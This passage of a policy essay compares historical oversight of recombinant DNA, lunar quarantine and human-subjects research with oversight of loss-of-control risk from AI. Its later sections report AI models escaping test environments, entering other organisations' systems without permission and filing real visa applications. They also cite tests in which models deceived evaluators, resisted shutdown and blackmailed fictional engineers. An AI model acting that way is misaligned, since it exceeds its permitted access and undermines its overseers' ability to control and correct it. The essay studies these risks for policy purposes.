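In several cases, agencies changed their rules in response to evidence, though slowly. NIH loosened its laboratory rules after experts had assessed the bacterium and experiments on mice had tested the original fear. NASA stopped isolating astronauts after samples from several landings had caused no harm. NIH's *Revised Review Process for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2022) attributes the decision to send fewer gene therapy trials to the RAC to "decades of experience". In 2019, NIH removed the committee's remaining roles in gene therapy and biosafety.

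By contrast, oversight of research on dangerous pathogens became stricter. Between 2012 and 2026 the government moved from reviewing such experiments to refusing to fund them, although nobody had traced an outbreak to one. The change was not a response to better evidence about the experiments, but it may still have been reasonable, because COVID-19 had shown how much harm a pandemic can do.

What separates these cases, I would suggest to any reader looking for a pattern, is whether anyone could test the fear safely.

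The cases differ in whether the feared harm could be tested in a laboratory. Biologists could give mice a tumour virus's genes and see whether the mice became infected, and NASA's laboratory could expose quail and seedlings to lunar dust. But nobody can find out whether an altered flu virus would cause a pandemic without risking one, or whether bacteria would grow on Mars without putting them there. So rules in those two areas have depended on estimates for decades, and officials have loosened or tightened them as opinions changed.

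The closures of 2025 had little to do with evidence about hazards. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that NASA disbanded more than half its advisory boards, and that the stated purpose of the executive order behind such closures was to "minimize Government waste and abuse". A committee's legal basis often decided whether it survived. According to the American Institute of Physics, the National Science Foundation closed 12 advisory committees in April 2025 but kept five that statutes required.

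Likewise, at NIH, a statute protected the NSABB but not the RAC's successor. Neither committee's fate depended on whether gene drives or altered viruses had become safer.

### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

Congress can legislate on research, and did so in the same month that Paul Berg's committee published its letter on recombinant DNA. On 12 July 1974 President Nixon signed the National Research Act, which gave ethics review of research on people a legal basis. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, an essay by Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, calls the Act a direct response to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades. The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972. Two years later the final bill passed the Senate by 72 votes to 14 and the House by 311 to 10.

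The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare chartered the RAC twelve weeks after Nixon signed the National Research Act. The Act required any institution that applied for the department's money for research on people to show that it had a review board, and it required the secretary to issue regulations. For recombinant DNA research, the department issued only guidelines.

Demonstrated harm may help bring statutory power, and the cases are more comparable than they first appear. Representative Paul Rogers and Senator Edward Kennedy chaired the subcommittees that wrote the National Research Act after people had been harmed. In 1977 they introduced the administration's bill to extend the recombinant DNA rules to the whole country. The same department was involved, but nobody had been hurt, and neither chamber voted on the bill.

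NIH also already had rules in place by 1977, and the bills would have enforced much the same safety standards on more people, so a legislator could reasonably think the risk was already being managed. While Congress was still debating, specialists were becoming less worried about the standard bacterium. Tuskegee was a scandal as well as a harm because government doctors had knowingly wronged identifiable people, and Congress could decide that it should not happen again without estimating a probability.

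Congress legislated in 1974 despite the department's own rules. The bioethicist Alexander Capron, in a comment published with the Hastings Center essay, writes that the department issued regulations that year while "scrambling" to show Congress that no law was needed.

The Act was also weaker than its origins suggest. Capron points out that it covered only research that the department funded or conducted. Other agencies joined later, and Williams, in *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, counts 19 whose funding brings a study under their shared regulations, the Common Rule. A privately funded study can still fall outside these regulations, although the FDA has separate rules for the products it regulates and a few states, such as Maryland, go further. Even after harm had been demonstrated, Congress relied on a funding condition, as NIH did for recombinant DNA.

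The statute made the review boards permanent, because no official could abolish them to save money, but it did not secure a permanent national body. The Act authorised a standing advisory council on human research, but the department's leaders decided they did not need it after Congress created a broader temporary commission in 1978. The United States has had no national bioethics commission since 2017.

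The regulations were also much harder to change than the NIH Guidelines. In December 1981 a presidential commission recommended that all federal agencies adopt common rules on human research. It thought they could do so in 180 days, but they took until June 1991. The first attempt at a major revision began 20 years later and ended in 2017, after most of the sweeping proposals had been dropped or cut back. Change was slow mainly because so many agencies had to agree, rather than because of the statute. But a funding condition covers a whole science only if many agencies adopt it, so wide coverage may make the rules slower to correct.

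### Binding law without a victim

Planetary protection shows that governments can make binding law before anyone is hurt. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds before anyone had shown that any had occurred. The circumstances were favourable because the negotiators were mainly concerned with larger questions, such as nuclear weapons in orbit and claims to territory on the Moon. Governments also owned the spacecraft that would visit other worlds, so no industry stood to lose, and NASA and COSPAR had already written their own rules.

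Demonstrated harm does not always lead to new powers. After Gelsinger died in 1999, the FDA and NIH changed how they monitored trials, but the RAC did not get its vote back. The NSABB is a less clear example, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In December 2022 Congress gave the board a firmer legal basis through a law that Sekar's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023) describes as the first set of cross-cutting pandemic reforms since COVID-19 began. The U.S. Code section *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* requires the health secretary to establish the board, but the board's duty is still to provide "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations".

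A weaker version of the idea fits all of these cases. A demonstrated harm seems to matter most when a law would impose duties on people who can organise against it. Without one, legislators and diplomats have still agreed to laws that bind mainly governments, as the treaty does, or that set up advisers and coordinators, as the nanotechnology law of 2003 did. This conclusion rests on a handful of laws, and there might well be exceptions among others.

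### Why four cases cannot give a success rate

These precedents are on the list because people remember them. People tend to remember an early warning if it was connected with a famous conference, a Moon landing or a public row. Committees that met quietly for a few years and lapsed are much harder to find, as are hazards for which somebody proposed an oversight body, the government declined, and no harm followed.

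Such gaps can badly distort estimates of how often early bodies succeed. In an invented example, governments create 40 early bodies and 10 of them work. If writers remember half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, they know of five successes and three failures, and they put the success rate at 63% instead of 25%. Their estimate could also be too low, if failures make better stories.

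Even without this bias, there would be too few cases to estimate a success rate reliably. If the four American cases were a random sample and three had succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The cases are also not independent. NIH housed both the RAC and the NSABB, and NASA's two bodies grew out of the same worries in the same decade. Joshua Lederberg helped start the debate about alien microbes and later voted at Asilomar.

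It is unclear which cases count as successes. Many people thought the Apollo quarantine was one until researchers examined what had happened to the dust. People who admire the RAC's caution consider its early years a success, while those who think the danger was imaginary consider them a false alarm. Baskin and colleagues, who are among the admirers, describe the openness of the scientists involved as "thus far never replicated", which is a reason to doubt that the best-known precedent is typical.

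The RAC shows that advisers can change what scientists do, and the Apollo committee shows that legal powers do not guarantee containment. Measuring how often early oversight works would require a list of cases chosen without regard to outcome. The list could consist of every hazard on which the National Academies urged the government to act before anyone had been hurt, including those on which the government did nothing.

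## What the precedents show for loss-of-control risk from artificial intelligence

The precedents bear on whether the United States should name a body responsible for loss of control before AI has caused serious harm that way. Smaller failures have already happened. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 real but incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the genuine form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

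According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their test environments.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) agencies, calls such events "SI control incidents". In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator has set. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the President ordered agencies in September to say instead of "artificial intelligence". The definition covers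 only part of loss of control, which also requires that people cannot correct or stop the system. That does not appear to have happened yet.

The evidence is still better than any the RAC had in 1974. It is roughly as if biologists had already recorded altered bacteria escaping from laboratories, but nobody had fallen ill.

### Who is responsible today

The obvious candidate for this kind of oversight is a small office in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new name and remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page does not mention loss of control. The centre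 is also meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards, so it promotes the industry as well as testing its products.

CAISSI is also short of money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could distort the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The RAC's history supports both views, since one NIH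 director protected the committee and a later one tried to abolish it.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, deals mainly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. A model that was hard to control but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The risks of hacking and loss of control overlap, though, because a system good at breaking into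 computers is also better equipped to get around its own restrictions.

In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the government did not publish it (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Mascellino's account, it asks them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and to prevent models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. It also calls for an internal team and an outside auditor to check these controls, and for a board committee to oversee the work. These terms come close to addressing loss-of-control risk. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of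 accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force has a working group on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs the working group with the national cyber director, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies report incidents. The task force has told companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it will not tolerate delay. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

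At that meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027. Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force would ask the President's science advisers to assess three areas of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". Of all these official assignments, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it is an assignment to write a report. The report could still matter, because the President must tell Congress how he will respond to any public recommendations.

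Several proposals in Congress would create binding powers. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft under discussion would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

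*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. A bill they introduced in 2025 would set up a Department of Energy programme to test AI for dangers including loss of control.

| Arrangement | Who would act | Closest wording to loss of control | Does it bind companies? |
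|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's remit | Commerce Department | None; "demonstrable risks" | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | National Security Agency and others | None; hacking ability | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies themselves | Alignment and unintended hacking | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials under the director of national intelligence | "Model control and accountability" | It demands incident reports, but has announced no rule |
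| Federal guidance on incidents, October 2026 | The companies themselves | "SI control incident" | No |
| Lieu's bill | Department of Homeland Security | "Catastrophic harm", in the sponsor's words | If enacted |
| Senate draft | Commerce secretary | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | If enacted |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Department of Energy | Loss of control, by name | If enacted |

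In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Democrats have since returned to AI safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but none of their proposals appears to have become law.

Officials can still use general powers such as export controls and computer-crime law, much as the health and farm agencies relied on old quarantine laws when they confronted NASA. But as of early December, no federal body appears to have formal responsibility for loss of control, even though the risk is already recognized. The Center for American Progress notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists loss of control among the main risks of advanced AI, as a malfunction distinct from deliberate misuse.

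### How people have used the precedents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed comparison of AI risk with recombinant DNA. In that paper, *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked whether work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She used a list of discouraging features from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to the list, the danger was unlike earlier ones, the prediction was complicated and few eminent scientists were worried. The proposed remedies would also be of little use if the danger proved unreal, would provide little feedback, and had to begin at least 15 years ahead of the danger. If the scientists at Asilomar had succeeded despite similar difficulties, AI safety would look less hopeless.

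She found that recombinant DNA was partly similar to AI. Its risks were about as hard to assess, and most of the precautions, apart from better laboratory safety, were useful only if the danger was real. But the danger was less novel, because a new germ calls for the same kinds of precautions as an old one, such as gloves and quarantine. Leading molecular biologists also gave the warning about recombinant DNA, while in 2015 AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk.

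Some of these differences have since narrowed. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) notes that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading companies signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The remedies are also less specialised, because much of the new federal guidance on control incidents is ordinary computer security, such as giving a program no more access than it needs. Control incidents now provide feedback that nobody had in 2015. The problem is still novel, however, because it is not obvious that quarantine works on something that can look for a way out.

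AI researchers have also met at Asilomar, where a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, produced 23 principles for AI. The 1975 statement had much more effect, mainly because the RAC already existed and could adopt it, whereas no such body existed to adopt the AI principles. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 covered AI, but mainly its effects on biotechnology.

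People arguing about AI oversight in Washington do not always appeal to these cases. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter relies on this summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, and mentions no historical precedent. The June executive order takes the opposite position, that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation, and gives no historical example either. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars. Crash tests are a good model for open testing but not for early oversight, because cars had killed many people before the federal government began to regulate their safety.

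### Private money and a handful of companies

NIH's grant conditions covered most recombinant DNA research, but not the work that companies funded themselves. Self-funded companies develop almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government could attach conditions to the AI it buys, but a developer could give up federal contracts and keep most of its customers. A new committee modelled on the RAC would therefore have the same advisory role, but without the grants that made scientists follow the RAC's advice.

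Companies voluntarily sought approval from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), probably because they valued it. Congress could offer AI companies a similar bargain. The draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on them and exempt them from various state laws. In its letter, ARI warns against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The warning is reasonable, since a federal law overriding local rules in 1977 would have removed Cambridge's binding ordinance.

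AI is easier to oversee than nanotechnology in one important respect. The Environmental Protection Agency had to keep track of hundreds of products, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord. An official could call all six in an afternoon to find out which had not reported an incident this year.

Identifying the companies does not reveal what happens inside them. The first visa applications went in during May, and the public learned of them in October. The number of companies may also not stay small. CAISSI's page mentions its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Once a developer has released a model this way, it cannot recall the copies. This resembles the problem Collingridge described, and it is a reason to concentrate oversight on the period before release.

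### Can evaluations do what the mouse experiments did?

NIH relaxed its rules partly because researchers could test the original fear by giving mice a tumour virus's genes. AI developers run evaluations, often in a computer environment they have tried to seal off, to test what a model can do and how it behaves.

Evaluations can provide warnings. Wasinger and Yang mention published tests in which models tried to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers to preserve themselves. Evaluations can also suggest that a model lacks an ability needed to cause a particular harm. They are much worse at showing that a capable model is safe, because a model that can deceive evaluators may, unlike the virus, behave well only during the test.

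Rare failures are a further difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a control incident. If its true rate were 3 incidents per 1,000 tasks, it would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record:

**(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05**

So the test rules out rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just below that limit, a million customer tasks would still lead to almost 3,000 incidents. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real work. The result also applies only to the model tested, and developers replace their leading models every few months, whereas biologists could rely on the same laboratory strain of *E. coli* for years.

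The tests have also caused some of the incidents. The model that filed visa applications did so during a test, and the models that entered other organisations' systems got out of evaluation environments. Staff at the Lunar Receiving Laboratory were likewise exposed to moon dust while testing it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also advise using AI systems to attack those controls only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. Apollo's managers applied the same principle when they refused to test their barriers with Q fever.

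Evaluations can therefore justify tightening the rules, but unlike the mouse experiments, they currently provide a weak basis for loosening them. An AI oversight body would find it harder than NIH did to decide when a precaution was no longer necessary.

### Speed, secrecy and rivalry

NIH took nearly two years to turn the scientists' warning into Guidelines. At that pace, a rule about a particular AI model would take effect after the developer had replaced the model. NIH later amended its rules every few months, which would be fast enough to be useful. If Congress assigns responsibility for loss of control, it would do better to put the duty in the statute and let the agency choose and revise the tests.

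The RAC debated proposals in public, but AI oversight is becoming less public. The benchmarks under the June order are classified, the government has not published the framework for reviews, and CAISSI no longer releases its research. ARI (2026), in a coalition letter to the President, asked the government to publish the framework. The task force's leaders are all federal officials. If its other members are too, the law on advisory committees does not require it to meet in public.

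Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But secrecy stopped gene therapy researchers from learning from one another's halted trials. An agency could keep the technical details private and still publish the number and type of control incidents and how long each company took to report them.

International rivalry matters most when safety measures would delay a release. Apollo is the closest parallel, because Kennedy's deadline left the quarantine committee with little chance of changing the capsule. The June order likewise lists "global AI dominance" among its aims. The United States and the Soviet Union still agreed on planetary protection during the space race, but no private industry stood to lose from that agreement, whereas AI companies might lose from one now. Rivalry is a serious obstacle to a rule that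 would hold back an American model for months, but a much weaker objection to assigning someone to collect incident reports, which take companies very little time to write.

### The case for naming a body now

The RAC is the best precedent for designating an oversight body early. NIH chartered it before scientists had agreed on any rules, so the committee could write them, hear objections when they were too strict, and change them when the evidence improved. Waiting for an accident would have delayed the committee indefinitely.

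A similar body for AI could begin work while the failures are still minor. Responsibility is now divided among a standards agency, an intelligence agency, a temporary task force and the companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. Without a designated body, each company may know about its own incidents while nobody looks for a pattern across them.

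One counterargument is that the scientists the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) dealt with in 1975 were unusual, because they had raised the alarm themselves, wanted someone to write rules, and depended on federal grants. AI companies compete for customers and investors, which makes them more like the gene therapy researchers of the 1990s, many of whom ignored their duty to report serious adverse events to NIH.

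This is a strong objection to copying the RAC but a weaker one to naming a body, because NIH had not been checking for missing reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective if the government takes part. To do so, the government would have to check for missing reports and penalize companies that withhold them. A legal duty to report would be fairly easy to meet, because an AI company that keeps adequate records can report what its agents did even if it cannot prove that they are safe.

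### The case against

The Apollo program is the most troubling argument against designating an oversight body early. The quarantine committee could not keep the capsule closed, but its existence and NASA's public assurances gave people who might have objected reason to think that someone was handling the problem.

An AI oversight body that could not delay a release might provide the same false comfort. It could also make legislation less likely, as the NIH Guidelines may have done in 1977. The accord already poses some of this danger. Its outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

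The committee started too late to influence the capsule's design, which is part of the answer. It also had one real success, when NASA improved the laboratory's procedures because it needed David Sencer's signature to certify the building.

An AI oversight body would similarly need to control something a company must have before it releases a model. The draft Senate bill would provide this control through the power to block unsafe models. Lieu's shutdown order would help if a company could stop a dangerous model but did not want to. It would help much less in a loss of control, because the company could not carry it out.

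Carbon nanotubes are a better example for opponents of a new body. The Environmental Protection Agency restricted some producers without a new regulator or statute, because the law already required companies to notify it before making a new chemical. AI developers have no equivalent duty, since reviews under the June order are voluntary. The nanotube case is therefore a good argument for giving the work to an existing agency if Congress first requires companies to tell that agency what they are about to release.
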